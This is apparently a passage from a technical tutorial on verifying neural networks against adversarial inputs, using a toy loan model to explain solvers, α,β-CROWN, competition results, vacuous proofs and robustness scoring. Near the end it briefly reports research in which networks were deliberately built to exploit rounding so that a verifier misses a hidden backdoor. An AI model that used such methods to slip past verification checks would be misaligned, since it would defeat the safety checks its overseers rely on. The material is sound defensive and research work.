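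Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used mixed-integer programming. They put much of their effort into first calculating tight limits on every neuron, so that fewer ReLUs needed a δ. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) describes the choice at the time as one between slow, exact mixed-integer solutions and faster approximations that could leave a query undecided.

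Branch and bound starts with the approximation and refines it only where necessary. The tool calculates a limit on the model's score over a whole set of records at once. If even the lowest possible score in the set leads to rejection, no record in it is adversarial, and the tool discards the set. Otherwise it divides the set and tries again. On the loans, the search could go like this:

| Records | Lowest possible s | Result |
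|---|---|---|
| o = 9 | 0.39 | discard |
| o = 8, t ≤ 10 | 0.30 | discard |
| o = 8, t = 11 | −0.16 | (8, 11, 0.727) is adversarial |
| o = 7 | −0.30 | (7, 10, 0.7) is adversarial |

The domain constraints speed this up. When o is 9, the ratio rule keeps r at 0.818 or above. Without it, r could fall to 0.7 and s to −0.2, and the tool would have to keep dividing the set.

The tool has to divide less when its limits on each neuron are tighter. The simplest way to get limits is to pass a range of values through the network layer by layer, but the ranges soon become too wide. Suppose one neuron computes t − o, the number of closed accounts, and a later one adds o back. With o from 7 to 9 and t from 9 to 11, t − o ranges from 0 to 4, and adding the range of o gives 7 to 13. The true result is t, which ranges from 9 to 11. Linear bound propagation keeps each neuron's limits as linear expressions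 in the inputs, so the two o's cancel.

At an unstable ReLU, the tool replaces the bent line with two straight ones, an upper and a lower bound. For the loan score, the output a can't lie above the line (s + 0.4)/1.4 or below a line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1. At s = 0.3, the true value of a is 0.3, but the upper line allows values up to 0.5. Splitting the ReLU into its active and inactive cases removes this slack.

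α,β-CROWN, the winner of the competition in both 2025 and 2026, works this way on a GPU. The α part uses gradient ascent to choose the slopes that give the tightest limits, and the β part takes account of the splits made so far. Gradients thus serve both sides: PGD uses them to find a bad record, and α,β-CROWN uses them to show that none exists. For smaller networks, it can also hand the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

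Other verifiers differ mainly in how they organise the search. NeuralSAT learns from conflicts, as SAT solvers do, so it needn't explore the same contradictory combination of neuron states twice. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also splits on neurons, and the choice of neuron matters a good deal. Davis (2026) added lookahead to both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, so that they try out possible splits before committing to one, and reports consistent speed-ups.

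### Finding the smallest successful change

A query with a fixed budget determines whether a successful change exists within that budget. The tester can find how small a successful change can be by repeating the query with different budgets. If one budget gives "sat" and a smaller one gives "unsat", the size of the smallest successful change lies between them, and the tester can keep halving the gap. Papusha and colleagues use this method, which works because raising the budget never removes a solution.

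Suppose a tester wants the smallest change in r that can fool the loan model, while o and t may still move by 1 each. The tester can search for it by setting a limit on the change in r and repeatedly halving the interval. A limit of 0.1 gives "sat", 0.05 gives "unsat", 0.075 gives "sat" and 0.0625 gives "unsat". The limits converge on 0.0727, the difference between 8/10 and 8/11, and ten halvings would locate it to within 0.0001. The solutions can also shorten the search. If the first "sat" comes with (8, 11, 0.727), the tester can immediately ask for an adversarial record with a smaller change in r, and can stop if the answer is "unsat" because no such record exists.

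Papusha and colleagues compressed images of handwritten digits to 30 numbers each and trained a network with 20 ReLUs on them. The solver found a change of at most 0.4 in each number that turned a "1" into a "7". The network was tiny and only 72% accurate, so the experiment demonstrates the method more than its usefulness. The researchers also set no rule for which combinations of the 30 numbers could come from a handwritten digit.

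Mixed-integer solvers can minimise the distance directly. Repeatedly querying a solver with different budgets gives only a range for the smallest change if the solver returns "unknown" for some of them. An attack such as PGD gives only an upper bound on the smallest change.

### Activation patterns as paths

A tester can also apply symbolic execution to a network by treating each ReLU as a branch with an active and an inactive side. Each path is then an activation pattern, a list of which units are active. For a fixed pattern, both the network and its path condition are linear formulas.

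Concolic testing applies directly to neural networks, except that after each run the tool reverses the condition for one neuron instead of one branch. Sun and colleagues published such a tool in 2018. The loan model has a single ReLU, so there is only one condition to reverse, which gives s ≤ 0. With the domain constraints added, the solver's first solution is already adversarial.

In a larger network, reversing one neuron among thousands rarely changes the decision. Concolic testing of networks therefore aims mostly at coverage, meaning inputs that put the neurons into states earlier tests didn't reach, and checks each new input for errors. Each of its formulas is easy to solve but covers only one pattern. A verifier's formula covers all the patterns and leaves the choice among them to the solver, so the solver can return "unsat" for the whole budget.

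### What current tools can solve

The yearly competition gives the best evidence of scale. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 3,373 main-track queries in 24 sets of tasks. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost and, for most sets, capped the combined time limits at about six hours. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 queries, or 94%. Vibecheck, a verifier built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

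The results for single tasks vary much more. These are some of α,β-CROWN's from 2025:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 64.5% |
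| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 62.5% |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers, which use the architecture behind large language models, are far smaller than the photograph classifiers but are among the hardest to verify, even after their designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced one type of layer with a simpler one. α,β-CROWN answered all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those queries allowed only one pixel to change.

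These shares don't predict the success rate on other networks. The designers of the three image tasks in the table removed queries that a basic bound calculation could settle, so the remaining ones are harder than usual. But entrants can tune their tools for each task and vote on which tasks count.

One of the 2026 tasks gives a sense of what happens with more time. Its designer trained six image classifiers to resist small changes and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 queries for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out. Most of the timeouts were on two networks that classify small photographs (CIFAR-10), one wider than the other. α,β-CROWN proved the narrower network correct and robust on 66.0% of the images and timed out on 6.6%, compared with 60.3% and 14.3% for the wider one. Counting the timeouts, the true share could be as high as 72.6% for the narrower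 network and 74.6% for the wider one, so 1,000 seconds per image was not enough to determine which is more robust.

### Why verifiers run a gradient attack first

A single adversarial input is enough to answer a query, however the tool found it. Many verifiers therefore run an attack that takes seconds first, and start the slower search only if the attack fails. NNV, for example, first tries a fixed number of sample inputs. Agate instead runs an attack in parallel with its proof search.

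SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, runs PGD and then makes one attempt at a proof with linear bounds, without branching. It found 1,007 adversarial inputs, 85% of the 1,182 that α,β-CROWN found, but proved only 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Most of the extra work in a full verifier goes into showing that no adversarial input exists.

PGD still misses some adversarial inputs. One task in the 2025 competition used networks with adversarial inputs planted where PGD was unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN found an adversarial input in each of the 50 cases, NeuralSAT found one in 30 cases, and CORA, another verifier, found none.

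The quick attack works so well in the competition partly because most of the competition's queries limit each input separately, and PGD can satisfy such limits by clipping. When the query includes the loan rules, PGD's usual result, (7, 11, 0.7), breaks r · t = o, so it doesn't answer the query. A tester who adds domain rules to a verifier should therefore replace plain PGD with an attack that respects them, such as CAPGD, so that the solver doesn't have to search for inputs the attack could have found.

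### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues proved that these queries are NP-complete for ReLU networks, and Kantchelian and colleagues proved the same for tree ensembles. A proposed answer is easy to check because only linear constraints remain once the activation pattern is known.

The hardness proof resembles the one for denial constraints, but it encodes the logical formula as a network. Take the clause "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

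1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 0 if the clause fails and 1 if it holds, and it uses one ReLU. Adding up such expressions counts how many clauses hold. The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, so the network needs a second output to catch them. For each input x, the expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. A query that requires every clause to hold and the second output to be 0 has a solution exactly when the formula does.

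One competition task consists of 100 networks built on this principle from random formulas with up to 100 variables. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all of them, while PyRAT solved 59. Because the problem is NP-complete, no known method stays fast on all large networks, though individual queries can still be easy. Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so 50 can produce about 10^15 cases.

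The difficulty of exact verification depends on how many neurons are unstable within the budget, which can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Relusplitter, a tool used for another of the tasks, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons are unstable. α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the 2025 queries in that task. Larger models and larger budgets both tend to mean more unstable neurons, so exact verification still concentrates on small networks and small changes.

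### Verification with real domain rules

There is little published verification work on rules like those in the loan data. Until 2026, the competition's standard query language was one obstacle. According to Ladner and colleagues, VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express properties involving linear arithmetic constraints, so it could not express even o ≤ t. Version 2.0 can express these constraints and non-linear operations. But every task in the 2026 main track also came in the old format, and none of the tasks described in the two reports involves verifying a table record under rules that relate its columns.

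Some designers worked around the old format by building the rule into the network. One team needed a condition relating inputs to outputs, so it added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. A tester could handle o ≤ t the same way, by adding an output that computes o − t and requiring it to be at most 0. The second output of the formula networks, which rejects values between 0 and 1, is also a domain rule built into the network.

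A task about electric power grids applies the idea to non-linear rules. A network predicts how much each generator should produce, and extra layers use squares, sines and cosines to calculate how far the prediction violates physical constraints. α,β-CROWN solved 91.3% of these queries in 2025, so current tools can handle multiplication inside the network. However, the rules apply to the model's predictions, and Kaulen and colleagues note that the changes to the inputs do not exactly match physical laws.

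Another option is to place a generator in front of the classifier. In one task, a generative model turns a few numbers into a sheared image of a digit, and the solver searches over those numbers. Every solution is therefore an image the generator can make, and its validity depends on how good the generator is. Three tools answered all 72 queries in 2025. For the loans, replacing r with o/t inside the model similarly ensures that every solution satisfies r = o/t.

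The sentence task shows what can go wrong without such a step. Its designers converted sentences into lists of 30 numbers and drew a box around the lists for each sentence's rewordings. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found a misclassified point in 647 of the 1,080 boxes, but the query doesn't require any of these points to represent an actual sentence.

Exact rules can also fail because computers round many fractions. In 2026, the organisers began checking the inputs in reported solutions against the query with no tolerance, because loosening the conditions can make an unsolvable query solvable. Under that standard, r · t = o would exclude every loan applicant in the example, including the original record, because standard binary fractions can't represent 8/10 or any of the other six ratios exactly. A tester can allow a small rounding error in r, or leave r out of the query and have the model compute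 it from o and t.

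## What happens when no valid input exists

A ratio rule with no allowance for rounding excludes every applicant in the loan example, so a solver that searches for an adversarial one returns "unsat". It returns the same answer when the rules are correct and no valid applicant can fool the model. A search that finds nothing has four possible explanations:

- The rules contradict one another, so no input satisfies them all.
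- Valid inputs exist, but none lies within the budget and the mutability limits.
- Valid inputs lie within reach, and the model classifies all of them correctly.
- A valid adversarial input lies within reach, but the search missed it.

The model has passed the test only if it classifies every reachable valid input correctly. Otherwise it is either untested or vulnerable.

Rules can contradict one another when different people write them. Suppose one rule defines the ratio of open to total accounts as a percentage, r = 100 · o/t, and another limits r to values from 0 to 1. An applicant with 1 open account out of 100 satisfies both, and so does anyone with no open accounts. But if other rules require at least one open account and fewer than 100 in total, no applicant can satisfy all the rules.

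If the original input is valid, the region around it always contains at least one valid input, however small the budget, because the original is at distance zero from itself and changes no fixed features. So if a solver finds no valid input within the budget, either a rule or the original record is wrong. For example, a clerk might have typed 0.08 instead of 0.8. Solver projection is an exception, because "unsat" there may only mean that the tester freed too few features.

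Asael and colleagues define their problem so that the dataset, which contains the original input, must satisfy every denial constraint. An original may violate rules that were learned with some tolerance for exceptions or from too little data. The rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues chose for the bank data rejected about 12% of genuine clients, and those that Sheatsley and colleagues learned from training data rejected a few genuine test records. A search around any of these records would exclude the record itself, which is the only input the tester knows to be real.

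### A robust model and a faulty rule

If the tester cuts the budget for r in the loan example from 0.1 to 0.05, r must stay between 0.75 and 0.85. Three valid records remain: (7, 9, 0.778) with a score of 0.19, the original (8, 10, 0.8) with 0.30, and (9, 11, 0.818) with 0.39. The model rejects all three, so no valid attack exists. PGD without the domain constraints still appears to succeed. It ends at (7, 11, 0.75), which the model approves with a score of −0.15, but this record is invalid because 7/11 is not 0.75.

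Suppose the tester adds a wrong rule, "t ≥ 9 implies r ≥ 0.9". A rule-learning program might produce it from a small sample in which every applicant with nine or more accounts had kept nearly all of them open. Every record in range has t ≥ 9 and r ≤ 0.85, so the rule excludes all of them, including the original. The solver again returns "unsat", but it would do so even for a model that approved everybody.

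This is a vacuous result, a test or proof that passes only because no input met its conditions. The statement "every valid input in range gets the right answer" is logically true when there are no valid inputs in range. Goldstein and colleagues use the same term for tests of the search-tree property that start from an out-of-order tree. The loan model is robust within this budget, so the conclusion is right, but the query with the wrong rule is not evidence for it.

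A wrong rule can hide an attack even when the region isn't empty. With the original budget of 0.1, the same rule leaves one valid record, (9, 10, 0.9), which the model rejects. The solver again returns "unsat", even though two genuine applicants within that budget can fool the model.

A region can also be so small that the original is the only valid record in it. This happens with a budget of 0.01 for r, and the query then only confirms that the model classifies the original correctly.

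Learned rules can rule out valid adversarial inputs for a whole dataset. Before Valiant's algorithm processes any data, its rules reject every record. With two yes-or-no features, for example, it starts with four clauses, and no record satisfies all of them. The algorithm deletes one clause when it processes the first training record, and the remaining three accept only that record. More data loosens the rules, but in the algorithm's strictest setting they still accept only the training records. The only possible valid attacks are then training records that the model already gets wrong, so a model with no training errors would pass every test.

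### What each tool reports

Most tools give the same result whether the model is robust or the rules are faulty. The table compares them on the loan query with a budget of 0.05 for r:

| Method | Correct rules | With the wrong rule added |
|---|---|---|
| QuickCheck, with r computed from o and t | passes 100 tests | gives up with no tests passed |
| Symbolic execution | no test case for approval | no test case for approval |
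| Solver | unsat | unsat |
| PGD | (7, 11, 0.75), approved but invalid | (7, 11, 0.75), approved but invalid |
| CAPGD, with a final distance check | no success | no success |

By default, QuickCheck aims for 100 passed tests and allows ten discarded inputs for each. An older version multiplies these numbers to set a limit of 1,000 discards, and returns GaveUp when it reaches that limit. Its function for checking whether a run succeeded returns false for GaveUp, so a script that uses the function won't count the run as a pass, but a script that only looks for a counterexample will.

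QuickCheck can give up even when valid inputs exist. Suppose the generator draws o, t and r independently, with r in steps of 0.01. The budget of 0.05 then allows 99 combinations, but only the original record satisfies r = o/t, because the other valid ratios, 7/9 and 9/11, fall between the steps. QuickCheck would pass about ten tests, all on the original record, before giving up at its thousandth discard. If the generator computes r from o and t instead, a third of its draws are usable and QuickCheck easily reaches 100 passes.

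A generator that filters its own values may never return. QuickCheck's suchThat keeps drawing values until one satisfies the condition, so the test hangs if none does. Yu and colleagues' formal model allows generators that produce an output with probability 1 and generators that never produce anything, which generate the empty set. If a generator has run for an hour without output, a tester can't tell whether it will ever produce one.

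A generator can be proved correct and still have this problem. If the predicate is contradictory, a generator that never returns anything is sound and complete, because there are no values for it to produce.

Hypothesis has more safeguards. Inputs that fail an assumption don't count towards the requested number of tests, so according to Hypothesis, a test that assumes an even number runs about 200 times to get 100 usable cases. If too many inputs fail, the filter_too_much health check stops the test. Hypothesis' *API Reference* describes this check as a performance warning that testers may suppress if they judge that it poses no problem. In the loan query with independent draws, one combination in 99 is valid, so the warning would probably appear even with the correct rules. If the tester suppresses it, the test can pass after checking only the original.

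If Hypothesis can't find enough inputs that satisfy the assumptions, it raises an `Unsatisfiable` error. Hypothesis' *Details and advanced features* explains that this is meant to catch testers who assume more than they intended. The error does not prove that the assumptions conflict, because a slow test function can also cause it. The documentation for a related error, `NoSuchExample`, warns that failing to find an example does not guarantee that none exists.

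A symbolic execution tool normally drops a path silently when the solver finds its condition unsatisfiable. Programs contain many impossible paths, and reporting each one would make the useful results hard to find. The tester sees only that no test case reaches a certain line, which may be because the line is unreachable, an assumption is wrong, or the tool ran out of time. KLEE does report an error if an assumption can't be true on the current path, unless the tester turns the message off. The best way to find the other cases is to check which lines no test reached.

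A solver returns "unsat" for both loan queries, but many solvers can also return an unsat core, a subset of the conditions that can't all hold at once. With the wrong rule, one core consists of t ≥ 9, r ≤ 0.85 and the rule. This core doesn't include the model, so the tester can see that the result is vacuous.

The solver might instead return a core containing the ratio rule, the budget and the condition s ≤ 0, which also contradict one another because the counts are whole numbers. A tester who saw only this core would not notice the wrong rule. A core without the model proves that the query is vacuous, but the query may also be vacuous when the core includes the model.

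An "unknown" result may mean the solver reached a time limit or the formula contains non-linear arithmetic that the solver can't fully handle. Many solvers can report the reason, which helps the tester decide whether to allow more time or rewrite the rule. An adversarial input may still exist after an "unknown" result.

Gradient attacks give the least information. PGD always returns a record, valid or not, and a constrained attack that finds nothing reports only that it failed. If the attack calculates penalties, however, a tester can detect a faulty rule before the first step by logging the original record's penalty, which should be 0 for a valid record. The wrong loan rule is equivalent to "t < 9 or r ≥ 0.9", and its penalty is the smaller of the distances to meeting each condition, which is 0.1 for the original record.

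### Checks to run first

A few cheap checks expose most vacuous results before the main test begins:

1. Test the original record against each rule separately. In the loan example, this immediately identifies "t ≥ 9 implies r ≥ 0.9" as the problem.
2. Test the rules on genuine records that nobody used to write or learn them. If a rule rejects many of these records, it needs correcting.
3. Remove the condition that the model must be wrong, and solve the rest. The answer should be "sat". Then exclude the original and solve again, to confirm that the region contains at least one other valid record.
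4. Count the different valid inputs that the tool tested. A hundred passes on the original record amount to one test.
5. Replace the model with one that approves everybody. The test should now fail, and if it still passes, it can't detect any fault in the model.
6. Enter a few genuine records into the formula as fixed values, and compare the formula's output with the real model's. A difference means that the formula describes some other model.

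Several of these checks overlap, but no single check can replace the others. For example, with a budget of 0.1, the wrong loan rule passes part of the third check because (9, 10, 0.9) satisfies the rule. The rule fails the first check, though, because the original input breaks it.

A false rule can also exclude every adversarial record while leaving plenty of valid ones. Suppose the tester assumes that nobody has more than two closed accounts. With the budget of 0.1, five of the seven valid records satisfy this rule, including the original. The other two, (7, 10, 0.7) and (8, 11, 0.727), are the only adversarial ones, so the solver returns "unsat". This result is not vacuous, because the model does reject the five remaining records. Only the second check could reveal the mistake, and only if the genuine records include somebody with three closed accounts.

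When a genuine record breaks a rule that Valiant's algorithm learned, Sheatsley and colleagues point out that the tester can run the algorithm again on that record to delete the clauses the record breaks. The tester should first confirm that the record is correct.

### What random draws can establish

If a generator draws n inputs and none is valid, the result limits how common valid inputs can be. Let p be the chance that a single draw is valid. The chance that n independent draws all fail is

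(1 − p)^n

The largest fraction p of valid inputs that would still produce n draws without a valid one at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 draws without a valid input, a tester can say with 95% confidence that valid inputs make up less than about 0.3% of draws. After a million, the limit falls to about three in a million, but no number of draws brings it to zero.

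Hypothesis uses this kind of reasoning to decide when to stop. Until January 2026, it gave up after ten attempts for each requested test, or 1,000 attempts with the default of 100 tests. Hypothesis' *Changelog* reports that version 6.151.3 replaced the fixed limit with a statistical one. Hypothesis now stops only when the results give 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs would pass. If every attempt fails, reaching that confidence takes 459 independent draws, because 0.99^459 is just below 0.01. The developers made the change so that Hypothesis would tolerate assumptions that are slow to satisfy.

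The bound applies to the generator's draws, not to real applicants. If the generator draws r from the whole interval instead of a grid, no number of draws will produce a valid record, although seven exist within the budget of 0.1. If each draw consists of ten independent copies of the loan record, with r drawn from the grid, about one draw in 10^18 is valid. A billion failed draws would show only that the share of valid draws is below three in a billion, which is three billion times the true share.

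The calculation also assumes that the draws are independent and come from a fixed distribution. A tool breaks this assumption if it adjusts later draws according to earlier results, as targeted property-based testing does, or if it avoids repeating inputs. Avoiding repeats can be an advantage when there are few possible inputs. Hypothesis, for example, can stop once it has tried them all, so it tests a function of the integers from 0 to 19 only 20 times. If it has tried all 99 combinations on the loan grid and found none valid, no confidence level is needed. Hypothesis describes its tracking of the search space as good but not perfect, so a tester who relies on this should count the cases.

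The same arithmetic limits what a successful test shows about the model. If the model answers correctly on 100 independently drawn valid inputs, up to about 3% of draws could still be adversarial. With only ten valid inputs, up to 26% could be. The bound also doesn't cover valid inputs that the generator can't produce. Yu and colleagues point out that a generator restricted in this way tests a weaker property than the stated one, and advise testers to choose the restriction openly rather than discover it by accident.

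### How far to trust "unsat"

When a correct solver returns "unsat", it has proved that no values satisfy the formula. This shows that the model is robust only if the formula includes the deployed model's weights and any scaling the system applies to the features first. The formula's rules must also not exclude genuine inputs, and the original label must remain correct everywhere within the perturbation budget.

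Rules that are too loose are harmless when the answer is "unsat". Adding a rule can only remove solutions, so a formula that has no solution under loose rules has none under stricter ones. A tester can therefore start by solving the query without any domain constraints. If the loan model subtracted 3 instead of 3.5, the lowest score within the budget of 0.05 would be 0.35, at the impossible record (7, 11, 0.75). The solver would return "unsat" without the ratio rule, so no mistake in the rules could have caused the result. For the actual loan model, the unconstrained query returns "sat", so the proof depends on the ratio rule.

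Rounding can make the formula and the program give different results even when every weight is right. Solvers often use exact real arithmetic, or perform floating-point operations in a different order from the deployed model. Suppose a model computes s = 1 + z − 1 with z = 10^−17 and rejects when s is above 0. In exact arithmetic, s is 10^−17, so the model rejects. In standard double precision, 1 + z rounds to 1, so s is 0 and the model approves.

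Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that this can happen with trained networks. They used a complete verifier, which should in theory settle every query correctly, and searched for images close to the boundary of what it had declared safe. The network misclassified some of these images when it actually ran. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues deliberately built networks that exploit rounding. They could hide a backdoor, a special input pattern that changes the network's behaviour, so that the verifier missed it.

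Some proofs are still useful despite these results. In the loan query with a budget of 0.05, the lowest valid score is 0.19, while rounding errors in double precision are around 10^−15. A tester can add a safety margin by searching for s ≤ 0.001 instead of s ≤ 0. If that query also returns "unsat", every valid record scores above 0.001, which is ample margin for rounding errors in a model this small. In a large network, rounding errors accumulate over many operations, so the tester has to calculate or conservatively estimate the margin.

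The solver may also contain a bug. The tester can check a "sat" answer by running the model on the input the solver returns, but an "unsat" answer comes with no input, so some solvers produce a proof that a much simpler program can verify. SAT solvers have done this for years. Isac and colleagues added proofs to the Marabou verifier in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). They tested it on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where it produced proofs in nearly all cases with little extra computation.

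For linear conditions, such a proof is a list of multipliers that combine the conditions into an obvious contradiction. The loan query needs one argument for each value of t:

- If t = 9, the ratio rule gives o = 9r and s = 5.9r − 4.4. Since r is at least 0.75, s is at least 0.025.
- If t = 10, then o = 10r, which is at least 7.5. As a whole number, o is at least 8, so r is at least 0.8 and s is at least 0.3.
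- If t = 11, then o = 11r, which is at least 8.25. So o is at least 9, r is at least 0.818 and s is at least 0.39.

In every case, s is above 0, which contradicts s ≤ 0. Finding this proof may take a long search, but checking it takes only multiplication, addition and rounding up to the next whole number. If t is 10 or 11, the contradiction depends on the domain constraint that o is a whole number.

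Checking the proof means we don't have to trust the solver, but the formula could still be wrong. The wrong rule allows an even shorter proof: t is at least 9, so r is at least 0.9, but the budget limits r to 0.85. Every step is correct, and the proof never uses the model's score.

### Scoring the failed attempts

Researchers who publish a robustness score have to decide how to count every test record, including those for which the search failed. Sheatsley and colleagues counted uncorrectable records as correctly classified, which greatly affected the accuracy they reported for the phishing data.

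A reasonable argument for their choice is that an invalid record can't occur in practice and that particular attack has failed. But the failure doesn't show that the original record is safe. In the loan example with a budget of 0.1, PGD's output (7, 11, 0.7) can't be corrected if the solver may change only r. The model would count as having withstood the attack, although two valid applicants can fool it. *FraudBench*'s filtered score similarly counted attacks that ended at invalid records in the loan model's favor.

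A more informative method uses three categories. A record counts as attacked if the tester has a valid adversarial input for it, and as safe if a solver has proved that none exists. Everything else is undecided, including timeouts, uncorrectable outputs and attacks that found nothing. With A attacked and U undecided records out of N, the share of records that are truly vulnerable satisfies

A/N ≤ true rate ≤ (A + U)/N

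Suppose that of 100 records, 30 are attacked, 55 are proved safe and 15 are undecided. The true rate lies between 30% and 45%. Reporting a single number requires an assumption about the undecided records:

| Treatment of the 15 undecided records | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 30% |
| Leave them out | 35% |
| Count them as attacked | 45% |

Leaving out the undecided records amounts to assuming that they are vulnerable as often as the others. There is little reason to expect this, because they are the records that were hard for both the attack and the solver.

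If the tester had run only the attack, without a solver, the 70 records where it failed would all be undecided, and the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. A feasible success rate is therefore a lower limit on vulnerability. A better attack can raise that limit, but lowering the upper limit requires proof that some of the undecided records have no valid adversarial input.

Vacuous results don't belong in the safe category. Suppose that 10 of the 55 records proved safe break one of the rules in their original form. Until the tester corrects the rule or the record, those 10 are also undecided, and the interval widens to between 30% and 55%. It helps to list them separately from timeouts, because more computing time won't resolve them.

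Comparisons between models should use the whole interval. Suppose the first model's true rate is between 30% and 45%, and a second model has 20 attacked and 40 undecided records out of 100, which puts its true rate between 20% and 60%. The second model has fewer known failures but could be either more or less vulnerable. It may have fewer only because its network was harder for the solver to analyze.

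The interval describes only the 100 records the tester examined. If those records are a random sample of a lender's applications, the range for all applications is wider because of sampling error. The standard 95% calculation puts the lower end at about 22%, based on 30 cases in 100, and the upper end at about 55%, based on 45 in 100. Testing more records would reduce the sampling error, but the 15-point gap between 30% and 45% would shrink only if the tester settled some of the undecided records.
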